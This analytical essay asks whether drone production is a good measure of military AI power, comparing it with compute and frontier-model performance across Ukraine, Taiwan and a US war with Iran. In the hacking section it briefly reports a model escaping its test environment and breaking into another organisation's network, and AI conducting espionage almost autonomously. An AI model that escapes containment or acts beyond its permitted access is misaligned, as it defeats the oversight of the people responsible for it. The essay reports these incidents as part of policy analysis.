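*Evolution Not Revolution*, published in February 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Scharre works, argues in detail against calling drones a revolution. It concentrates on the war up to August 2023 and finds that people still piloted most drones and that drones worked together through their operators, not as autonomous swarms. The drones' small warheads limited them to local effects. Each side quickly copied the other's successes, often with commercial parts, so neither kept an advantage for long.

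CNAS considered drones more important for surveillance and finding artillery targets than for strikes. Many small drones together could not match an artillery barrage, and an FPV drone was more likely to disable a tank than destroy it. Drones had not replaced air forces or won control of the air. They made it harder to concentrate troops and surprise the enemy, but offensives were still possible after long bombardment.

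Most of this has held up. Neither side uses true swarms in large numbers, each still copies the other quickly, and neither controls the air. The judgement about artillery has held up less well, because drones caused about 70 percent of Russian losses by September 2026. CNAS was describing a year in which Ukraine made 800,000 drones, about a ninth of the number Ukraine expects to make in 2026. CNAS also acknowledged that more autonomous and better connected drones might eventually revolutionise war.

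Davis, who thinks cheap drones have already changed the character of war, replies with costs and production rates. One Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 FPV drones, so even if only one drone in ten succeeded, the same money would buy 13 successes. The comparison assumes in the missile's favour that it always works, but it also favours the drones by counting a disabled tank as equal to a destroyed one. Each month, a single Ukrainian company makes over 30,000 drones, while the whole United States makes 50,000 shells of the standard 155-millimetre calibre.

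The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Davis also thinks that artillery and tanks keep their roles, that drones work best alongside them, and that more drones require more people. Whether the result counts as a revolution depends partly on how the word is defined.

Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued more broadly in the peer-reviewed journal *International Security* in 2022 that air warfare is a lasting competition between hiding and finding, in which drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming and need support from other forces. Their cases predate Russia's full-scale invasion and mostly involved larger, scarcer drones. An army that expects to lose thousands of drones a day can tolerate a vulnerability that would ruin a small fleet. Still, the fog over Kramatorsk and the spread of fibre-optic cable are good examples of the competition they describe.

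Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, compares drones with the "revolution in military affairs" that many strategists expected after the 1991 Gulf War. Satellites, precision weapons and computer networks seemed likely to give the United States lasting dominance. The strategist Colin Gray warned in 1996 that opponents would adapt, that commercial technology would spread especially fast, and that each new capability would create a new weakness. Wirtz expects drones to follow the same course and thinks a well-coordinated modern force might break through a drone defence before the drones could have much effect.

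No army has tested that last idea against a defence as dense as Ukraine's. Gray's other warnings seem right, but they don't make drones unimportant. Once everyone else has a technology, a country gains no advantage by having it but is seriously handicapped without it. Drone capacity might therefore be better for identifying countries that have too little than for ranking those that have plenty.

The Modern War Institute's *Drones Are Not the Future of War* objects that drones can't seize ground, hold it or make a population submit. This is a serious limitation for Russia, which wants to take territory. It matters less to Ukraine, which can achieve much of its aim by preventing Russian soldiers from holding the ground they reach, though it still needs infantry to occupy its own positions.

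### Bronk's objection and the glide bombs

Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, accepts that small drones have transformed infantry combat but argues that they wouldn't help the United States much against China. In *America's Drone Delusion*, Bronk (2025) attributes their dominance in Ukraine to unusual conditions. Neither side controls the air, both lost many of their best armoured units early on, and artillery ammunition has been scarce. The front lines are thin and more than 600 miles long, and small groups of infantry attack fixed defences across minefields.

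Bronk thinks drones only partly explain what happened on the ground, even in Ukraine. He argues that Ukrainian troops lost important positions in 2024 and 2025 mainly because Russian aircraft were dropping hundreds of glide bombs a week. These bombs weigh 500 to 3,000 kilograms, compared with a kilogram or two for an FPV's warhead, and can destroy deep fortifications. The aircraft released them from more than 40 miles behind the front, where Ukraine had no effective way to stop them.

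This is a good argument against inferring a weapon's importance from its share of casualties, because drones can cause most of the daily losses while bombs determine who holds a fortified town. But Bronk wrote in December 2025, and Russia was losing ground by the following autumn. His explanation has to account for that change, perhaps through fewer effective bomb attacks or a shortage of Russian infantry. Drones could also explain it, and we can't tell from the territorial figures alone which of these causes was responsible.

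Bronk also observes that millions of small drones have not allowed either Russia or Ukraine to defeat the other. But both sides are well supplied with drones, so this is little evidence of what would happen in a war where only one side was.

### What would transfer to a war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would take place mostly at sea and in the air. Bronk puts the range of the fibre-optic FPVs in common use at about 24 kilometres. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and the American base on Guam is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. An FPV launched from Taiwan or a nearby boat could attack landing craft near the beach, but it would be useless to aircraft and ships trying to help from a distance.

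Bronk therefore argues that Taiwan and the United States need different weapons. Taiwan could benefit greatly from hundreds of thousands or even millions of small drones to defend its beaches, along with cheap ways to stop Chinese drones. The United States would need long-range missiles to attack ships and aircraft. It would also need expensive interceptors such as the Patriot and SM-6 to protect its bases from Chinese missiles, because quadcopters can't intercept ballistic missiles or fast jets.

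Longer-range drones would be more useful, but Bronk expects even simple ones with the range and performance for the Pacific to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That seems high for range alone, since a $35,000 Shahed-type drone can fly at least 1,500 kilometres and could reach Taiwan from Okinawa or the northern Philippines. Hitting a ship is harder. At 180 kilometres an hour, a drone would take more than three hours to fly 600 kilometres, and a ship moving at 30 kilometres an hour could travel 100 kilometres in that time. Much of the extra cost comes from giving the drone either a data link or the ability to search for the ship on its own, and from making it able to survive the ship's defences.

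Bronk notes that China has the world's largest drone industry but gives priority to crewed aircraft, warships and missiles. China is on course to have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030 and already has about 60 modern airborne radar aircraft, while the US Air Force has 16 serviceable ones. If the country best able to build drones prefers other weapons, drone capacity may be a poor indicator of military strength in the Pacific. But China could also be starting with the weapons that take longest to build and leaving small drones for its civilian factories to make once a war starts.

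Cheap weapons could make expensive ones last longer, which is a reason to favor Horowitz's high-low mix despite Bronk's concern that money spent on drones can't be spent on missiles. China could send inexpensive drones along with its missiles, as Russia does, to make defenders waste Patriots. If American bases had thousands of $2,000 interceptor drones for the slow targets, they could save the Patriots for ballistic missiles.

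Other analysts also favour a mixture for Taiwan. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a force built around cheap short-range drones and air defences is unlikely to deter a Chinese invasion, and recommends crewed aircraft alongside drones with more range, autonomy and protection than those in Ukraine. In a second report, from June 2024, CNAS (2024) found that the region's geography puts the United States at a significant disadvantage, but that a war would probably be long and require mass production of affordable drones. Bronk is most concerned with the opening phase. Bronk and CNAS could both be right if expensive missiles and aircraft determine whether there is a long war and cheaper weapons help determine which side lasts through it.

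In an invasion of Taiwan, weather would affect the two sides differently from how it does in Ukraine. China could choose to attack in fog, which would hide a landing force from drone cameras. High winds would ground many small drones but also make it dangerous to land troops from boats. A calm, foggy day would be the worst for a defence that relied on drones, so Taiwan would need radar, mines and missiles that don't depend on a clear view.

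Taiwan would also have a much harder time than Ukraine replacing its losses. Ukraine receives parts and weapons across land borders with friendly countries, but Taiwan is an island that China could try to blockade. If Taiwan had 200,000 small drones and used them as fast as Ukraine makes them, about 19,000 a day, they would last ten or eleven days. They might last longer, because fighting on a few beaches would probably use fewer drones than fighting along Ukraine's 600-mile front. But new drones made in the United States or Europe would be of little use to Taiwan until ships or aircraft could deliver them.

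## What does drone production miss about general AI?

Drone production reflects very little of what general AI adds to military power. Armies use frontier models mostly to sort intelligence and choose targets, not to steer drones. Joshi, *The Economist*'s defence editor, told Schneider that he divides military AI into insight, autonomy and decision support. Insight means making sense of intelligence, such as spotting Russian tanks in satellite images, and decision support means helping commanders coordinate their forces. Drone production figures are somewhat related to autonomy but barely related to insight or decision support.

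General AI could also help a country break into enemy networks, read encrypted messages, write software, invent weapons and grow its economy. Only AI for intelligence and targeting has a substantial public record of use in war. Companies and researchers have demonstrated AI hacking, codebreaking and software writing outside war, while AI-designed weapons and AI-driven growth are still mostly forecasts.

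### Targeting in the war with Iran

The US military chose many of its targets in Iran with Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. Maven collects drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. The version at Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models put boxes around possible targets, and a person checks the labels.
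3. The user selects a target, and the software ranks the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Staff used to do this work across eight or nine separate systems and copy results between them by hand. Project Maven's founding director said that staff spent 97 percent of their time assembling the data. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war in choosing urgent targets.

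Computer vision is narrow AI. The general AI in Maven has been Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, which lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Steckler cites an official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the US government, who gave these approximate speeds:

| Method | Targets processed per day | Time to process 13,000 targets |
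|---|---|---|
| Before computer vision | Fewer than 100 | More than 130 days |
| Computer vision | 1,000 | 13 days |
| Computer vision and Claude | 5,000 | Under 3 days |

The last column is calculated for the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The comparison is rough, because processing a target is different from striking it and staff had prepared many targets before the war. But it suggests that computer vision was essential to the pace of the bombing, while Claude added more speed than an average day required. Claude may have mattered more on the first day, when the United States hit over 1,000 targets, or it may have reduced the number of staff needed.

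Accounts of Claude's importance differ. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, which relays a *Washington Post* report, describes a tool that the Pentagon would find difficult to give up. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* also calls it central. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on, because Maven could already combine data and assess damage before language models existed, and Claude did not recommend targets directly. It worked more like an interface to other software. These accounts can be reconciled, since a good interface can save analysts a lot of time even if another program finds the targets.

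The speed did not produce victory. By July, Central Command's chief had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A count of targets struck, like a count of drones, therefore measures activity without showing whether it achieves anything.

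Fast targeting can also spread errors faster. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. It was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, but American intelligence had apparently never updated its records. The original mistake was therefore in a database, not in Claude's reasoning. Defense One infers that Maven let planners move from a target list to a strike faster than they could check the list. This is plausible, but the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November.

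Better targeting can also reduce an enemy's drone production. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that 1,450 of the 13,000 targets, about 11 percent, were industrial sites. No public data show how many of these sites made drones or drone parts. A country that falls behind in drone production might still win the competition if it has good intelligence and long-range weapons to destroy the other side's factories, although Ukraine's dispersed workshops show how hard that can be.

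### Hacking and codebreaking

The best public evidence about AI hacking comes from espionage, accidents and tests, not from war. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes three incidents:

- In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself.
- In July 2026 a model escaped its test environment, found previously unknown vulnerabilities and broke into another organisation's live network.
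- By mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous hacking tools against several government bodies in an Asian country.

Booz Allen is a defence contractor that wants the United States to spend more on such capabilities, so its talk of a "critical threshold" deserves some caution. But AI companies have come to similar conclusions about their own products. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its Astra model's cybersecurity risk as "critical" and planned to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

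Armed forces are preparing to use such models too. A US Army task force has "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team of AI agents, including network analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The plan is for network defense and doesn't show that the agents can yet replace a human team.

Horowitz told Schneider that people overestimate how easy it is to get a cyberweapon into any given network. He cited Stuxnet, an extremely difficult operation that used malicious software to damage Iranian uranium centrifuges. AI has since made it much easier to find vulnerabilities, but it has helped less with other difficulties, such as reaching a machine that has no internet connection or predicting an attack's effects. A successful attack could stop a drone factory or corrupt the software on thousands of drones, and no one could foresee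 that from the victim's production figures for the previous year.

Codebreaking advanced quickly in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher and the company's Claude Mythos Preview model attacked HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages so recipients can verify the sender. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, the model found a symmetry in the underlying mathematics that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK yet.

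The same model made the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened form has seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. The attack is still impossible in practice because the defender would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

The findings announced in December are more serious because they concern cryptography already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than intended.

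In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was alarmed, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. One of its fears was that China might steal the work.

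There is no public evidence that any military has read an enemy's messages by using a weakness in encryption that AI discovered. If a military could do this, it might learn where the enemy's drone crews were, what they planned to attack and which parts their factories lacked. The advantage would shrink as the enemy adopted new encryption standards, but messages recorded before then would stay readable. A country could gain this advantage with a few data centres and no additional weapons.

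### Software, weapons research and economic growth

Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Military practice is less clear. CSIS found no public statement on whether AI writes any of Maven's code, though in March 2026 the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, praised Claude and OpenAI's Codex for coding.

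AI-written software could make existing drones more effective. If an enemy changes its jamming or camouflage, programmers using a frontier coding model might release an update in days instead of weeks. The model would run in a data centre. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that can run on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and that models capable of broader reasoning are too slow to make decisions on a drone. General AI is therefore more likely to help people build the small programs on drones than to replace those programs.

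There is much less evidence for AI-designed weapons. Horowitz suggested to Schneider that very capable AI might invent materials that are harder for radar to detect, sensors that find submarines, or a way for underwater drones to communicate. Schneider had said he would believe AI-driven science was about to matter on the battlefield if it produced a breakthrough in materials that engineers could put in weapons. No publicly known weapon used in war meets that test.

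Mathematics has progressed much faster, partly because a proof or an attack on a cipher can be checked without building anything. Even so, after Claude worked out the improved attack on AES in about a week, two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month checking it. A new missile or battery also needs prototypes, test ranges and factories. AI might reduce the number of failed prototypes, but it can't complete a two-year battery aging test in an afternoon unless simulation becomes good enough to replace the test.

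Economic growth works more slowly and affects everything a military buys. Suppose two countries have equal economies and each spends 3 percent of output on defence. If AI raises one country's growth to 10 percent a year while the other grows at 3 percent, the first will have nearly twice the other's defence budget after ten years. Drone production figures would eventually reflect the effect of AI if the country spent the extra money on drones, but not if it spent the money on submarines.

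### The case that frontier AI could outweigh any arsenal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make a strong version of this case. Eric Schmidt's co-authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Enough AI agents running on enough chips would amount to a skilled workforce, so a country could turn money directly into labour.
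2. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would speed up every kind of military research at once.
3. Some of that research could produce "superweapons", which would give their owner a decisive advantage.
4. A country that had superintelligence to itself might therefore dominate all the others, as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs.

The paper distinguishes two degrees of dominance. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's power grid and other infrastructure would give its owner a sweeping advantage but leave the victim's nuclear weapons usable. A country that could also find every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down every missile, would have what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", because it would no longer need to fear nuclear retaliation. A million FPV drones would be of little help to a country that had lost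 its electricity, communications and nuclear deterrent.

The cryptography results support the second step in one field, since models found in days or months what experts had missed for years. The third step is much more speculative. Finding submarines across an ocean would probably require many sensors as well as clever analysis, and a missile shield would require interceptors. The argument also depends on only one side having superintelligence. If two rivals got it within weeks of each other, each might develop defences against the other's new weapons.

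Hendrycks and colleagues take drones seriously, listing "next-generation drones" among the possible superweapons. They write that today's drones have a conventional but "increasingly pivotal" role, and that any state wanting to defend itself will almost inevitably have to mass-produce drones and robots. They worry that many countries depend on Chinese parts. They also concede that a superintelligence might design a complete missile defence and still have to wait for factories to build it, because the speed of construction could depend on a country's existing industry.

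*Superintelligence Strategy* also predicts that rivals would interfere before anyone gained a monopoly on advanced AI. A state that feared another's AI project could sabotage it with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Data centres are large and can't move, so long-range attack drones might give a country with mediocre AI another way to threaten them. Distance would protect most American data centres from Chinese or Russian drones, but data centres in Europe, the Gulf and East Asia are closer to potential enemies.

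### Horowitz's reply and the progress of 2026

Horowitz made three objections to this kind of argument in his 2025 conversation with Schneider. He doubted there would be a single moment when AI becomes general, because people keep changing the definition as machines improve. He said that inventing something differs from getting an armed force to use it. And he saw little reason to assume that the country in second place can't catch up. He worried that American companies might lead in AI while the Pentagon adopted it slowly, and that China might get the technology later but put it to use sooner.

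His point about adoption draws on his earlier research, which Steckler summarises as "adoption-capacity theory". It holds that how quickly an organisation adopts a technology depends on how much the organisation has to change as well as how much money it has. Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, uses the term "innovation fallacy" for the belief that inventing a technology matters more than spreading it. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept part of this, noting that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany used tanks more systematically in the second.

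Events in 2026 support Horowitz on adoption, with one large exception. Maven's user base grew quickly, reportedly from more than 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports the September figure, which a Pentagon official gave at a conference. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and American forces were using Claude in a major war less than 16 months later, slightly faster than the 18 months it took to get the LUCAS drone from concept to readiness.

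But Maven helps people do a familiar job faster, which requires less change than Horowitz had in mind. The Pentagon has not yet solved the harder problems. One official told the conference that it was short of secure computing power because it can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and it has asked Congress for money to build its own. Another said that the department was good at tactical uses but had not yet connected its supply chains well enough to sustain such a war for months or years. Steckler concludes that AI has made American airstrikes faster without fundamentally changing how the United States fights.

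Horowitz's doubt about a single threshold also looks right, but it is less reassuring than it was. Progress has come in many steps, some of them very large. Anthropic says that within one year language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. The NSA faced a sudden problem without anyone declaring that general AI had arrived. Gradual progress overall can produce abrupt changes in particular fields, and an abrupt change in encryption could matter a great deal.

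The evidence is divided on how quickly rivals can catch up. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that cheaper models made large gains in hacking during 2026, and Booz Allen finds that models around the world are quickly closing the gap with the leaders. A long monopoly on general capabilities is therefore unlikely. A specific discovery is easier to protect. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their cryptographic findings and are not publishing their methods. A rival with an equally good model might make the same discovery in a month, or might never look in the right place. Even a temporary lead could matter, since a government that could read its enemy's messages throughout a six-month war would lose little if the enemy's models caught up in the seventh month.

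Horowitz's reply therefore works well against the claim that the first country to build general AI automatically wins, but less well against the more modest claim that a lead of a few months could be worth more than many drones if the lead came at the right time and the armed forces were ready to use it.

### Would factories matter less or more?

General AI could reduce the value of drone factories. Better guidance would let an army use fewer drones for each hit, hacking could stop production, and new defences might destroy cheap drones for less than they cost to build. But AI could also make factories more important. If it gave every country good weapon designs, the ability to build them would separate strong countries from weak ones. For example, an AI-designed motor that needed no rare-earth magnets would weaken China's control over drone parts, but factories would still have to make four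 motors for each quadcopter.

The answer also depends on whether AI can run the factories. FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer, has operated a "dark factory" near Mount Fuji since 2001, where robots assemble other robots around the clock, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). This hasn't transformed the economy, because assembly is only one stage of production, and people still do much of the work of mining metals, making chips, building factories and repairing machines.

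Binder argues that once AI can do all human intellectual work, robots will take over the physical work too, and that a fully automated American economy could then double its output roughly every year. This is the "industrial explosion". Today, extra machines are of limited use without extra workers. If machines could do all the work, they could build more machines, which would build still more.

In a simplified model, a country's stock of machinery grows at a yearly rate of sy − d, where s is the share of output the country reinvests, y is the value of goods each dollar of machinery produces in a year, and d is the share of machinery that wears out each year. Suppose each dollar of machinery produces 80 cents of goods a year and 5 percent of machinery wears out. If the country reinvests everything, its machinery grows by 75 percent a year and doubles in about 15 months. If it reinvests half,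 growth falls to 35 percent and doubling takes more than two years. Annual doubling therefore requires very productive machinery and a country willing to consume little of what it makes.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, considers faster growth in three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce themselves without people, and finally machines build products atom by atom. It also discusses the case for output that doubles every week, and how natural resources might limit it. A forum post introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, raises the more basic objection that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely one is. No country has yet automated even one whole supply chain from the mine to the finished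 product.

Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to general AI but win the industrial one. As a rough calculation, suppose one country gets the necessary AI first, but its rival has three times as much industry. Both can double their industry at the same rate once they have the AI, and neither grows much before then. The first country overtakes its rival for good only if its lead is longer than about 1.6 doubling times (log₂ 3).

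| Time for industry to double | Lead in AI needed to overcome a threefold industrial disadvantage |
|---|---|
| One year | About 19 months |
| Three months | Nearly 5 months |
| One week | About 11 days |

If industry doubled every year, a rival only a few months behind in AI would keep its industrial advantage. If China were that rival, its present factories would matter more after general AI arrived than before. If industry doubled every week, those factories would give less of an advantage than a two-week head start. The calculation assumes that neither side attacks the other or runs out of metal and electricity, and both assumptions are doubtful. It also covers industry as a whole, not just drones. A country that assembled millions of drones from imported motors and chips would start with a much smaller advantage than its drone output suggested, because its robots could not build more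 robots without those imports.

### When a military loses access to a model

A country can have the world's best AI model while its armed forces can't use it. Private companies make the leading American models, and the Pentagon depends on agreements with them. Google, an early partner in Project Maven, left in 2018 after its employees protested against military work, and Palantir took its place.

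In CSIS's account of the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon sought the right to put Claude to "any lawful use" while renegotiating its July 2025 contract. The Pentagon had earlier accepted restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and Anthropic refused to drop them. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required defense contractors to remove Claude from products they supply to the Pentagon, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court with mixed results.

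This happened around the start of the war with Iran, so American forces kept choosing targets with help from a model their department had just banned. Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Claude was the only frontier model running in Maven, and adapting another to classified networks takes considerable work. By the time of the CSIS study, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had all agreed to supply models for classified networks, and Palantir says its software can work with different models. The United States could therefore replace Claude, but only because it has several leading AI companies and had time to make the change.

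In June, DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA had also lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). Two months later, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The government's testing programme was still voluntary, but VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so companies have less freedom in practice than "voluntary" suggests.

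America's allies are in a weaker position. In 2026 the US government temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5, days after its release, because of its hacking abilities. The US government could cut off an allied army that had planned around such a model, much as the Chinese government can cut off a drone maker's supply of motors. A drone maker can prepare by stockpiling motors. The closest equivalent for an army is to keep a copy of an open-weight model, which no supplier can take back, as Russian developers do with Llama and Qwen. But that model may be less capable, and the supplier can still decline to release the next one.

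## How does drone production compare with counts of chips and models, and could it be improved?

The main alternatives to drone production as an indicator of military AI power are compute and the performance of frontier models. Compute limits how much AI a country can train and run, and model performance shows how capable that AI is. Drone capacity shows how many weapons a country could equip with much simpler AI.

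| | Drone capacity | Compute | Frontier model performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Ability to make and replace cheap weapons | Ability to train AI and run it at scale | How capable the best models are |
| How visible it is | Output partly, spare capacity hardly at all | Large data centres fairly well, smuggled chips poorly | Released models well, secret ones not at all |
| How to inflate it | Count the cheapest drones, or quote capacity as output | Count planned data centres, or chips the military can't use | Train on the test questions, or pick favourable tests |
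| How fast it changes | Months for assembly, years for some parts | Months to years for a data centre | Overnight, when a company releases a model |
| When it matters most | In a war that outlasts the initial stock | Before a war and throughout it | When a lead of a few months is usable |

### How reliable the counts are

Drone capacity is easier to inflate than counts of chips or models, because a country can claim it without producing the drones. In June 2026 Ukraine claimed that it could build more than 30 million military drones and robots a year within a few years if its allies paid for them (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*). Its factories were probably on course to make about 7 million drones that year.

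Compute is harder to exaggerate than drone production, because few companies make AI chips and large data centres are difficult to hide. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collects this and other estimates of national compute.

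China's total computing power is much less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds, partly because of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

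The median smuggling estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. The low and high estimates give a range of 1.6 to 2.9 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be between 9 and 17 percent. The United States would still be far ahead. But the smuggling estimate leaves out computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad, which could matter a good deal.

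A bigger problem with compute as a military indicator is that armed forces own very little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The Pentagon can therefore be short of secure compute even though the United States has most of the world's supply. Drone output is closer to military use, since Ukraine's armed forces use most of the drones made there.

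Model performance is the most visible of the three measures, but the gap between countries is hard to measure. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. But Stanford's report describes the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026).

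These findings partly agree, because a small difference in score can represent months of progress. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index. That is only about 5 percent of GPT-5.2 Pro's score of about 152, but Epoch AI equates it with a lag of four months. Stanford also reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. This contradicts Epoch AI's index, probably because the two sources rely on different tests.

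Chip counts also go out of date faster than drone production figures. According to Stanford HAI, world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months, so a country's share of world compute is more useful than an old count of its chips. Ukraine's drone output is growing more slowly, from at least 4 million in 2025 to an expected 7 million in 2026.

Compute lasts longer than drones, though. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and a war over Taiwan could stop new supplies, but the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years. A drone maker that lost its supply of motors would have to stop production when its parts ran out, and the army would soon use up the drones it had.

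### Where five countries stand

| Country | Drones | Share of AI compute since 2022 | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Army acquiring 50,000 a year; no national total | 72% | In the lead since 2023 on Epoch AI's index |
| China | No public military total; estimated capacity of one billion a year after retooling | About 10% | Seven months behind on average |
| Ukraine | About 7 million expected in 2026 | No separate figure | None |
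| Russia | 7.3 million FPVs planned for 2026, according to Ukraine | No separate figure | None |
| Iran | No public total; over 4,400 launched in 39 days | No separate figure | None |

The compute shares come from Epoch AI's analysis of customs records and Chinese chip production. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China 15 percent. The methods differ, so the lower figure for China in the newer analysis doesn't mean that its share has fallen.

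Ukraine, Russia and Iran have very little compute. Poleg, using Epoch AI's data to August 2026, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. Russia's target is 1 exaflop by 2030, which is about 1,000 H100s at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, but could be nearly 30,000 at the 64-bit precision used to rank supercomputers. Even 30,000 would be less than 0.2 percent of the world's present total.

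The rankings disagree partly because countries build what they need. Ukraine and Russia make millions of drones because they are using them up in a war. The US Army was not fighting such a war, so its 50,000 drones a year are a better guide to its past priorities than to what American industry could make. Similarly, the American lead in compute mostly reflects commercial demand for AI.

China ranks first by a huge margin in estimated drone production capacity, but its military drone output is unknown. Comparing China's capacity with US output exaggerates the difference between the two countries.

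Ukraine's lack of a frontier model matters less than the table suggests, because its army can download open-weight models that are only months behind, though it still needs chips to run them. Chatham House (2026) argues that high defence spending and heavy investment in AI with both civilian and military uses may help smaller powers catch up. Ukraine's experience supports this for the narrow AI on drones, but not yet for frontier models.

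None of the three rankings predicts the outcomes of the 2026 wars well. The United States was far ahead of Iran in compute and models but did not achieve its objectives. The stalemate in Ukraine fits the two sides' nearly equal drone numbers, though two wars are far too few to show which indicator works best.

### National AI indices leave out weapons

Most national AI indices aren't designed to measure military strength. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts them into two non-military categories, those that assess AI development and adoption and those that assess governance and ethics, with a few doing both.

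Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, using weights chosen by a panel of experts (*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2024). Its eight categories range from research and education to infrastructure and public attitudes (Campus Technology, *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking*, 2024). None of them is military. If Ukraine doubled its drone output, its score would change only indirectly, for example through more private investment in AI companies.

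Broader indices have a similar focus. The Global AI Index from the British news company Tortoise covers implementation, innovation and investment. In 2024 it ranked the United States first, China second and Britain fourth, according to Chatham House. WITSA (2026), an international association of technology industry groups, scores 105 economies on 83 indicators and emphasises that few of those economies are good at forming and funding AI companies. These indices may help a government plan its AI industry, but they are poor evidence of which army uses AI well.

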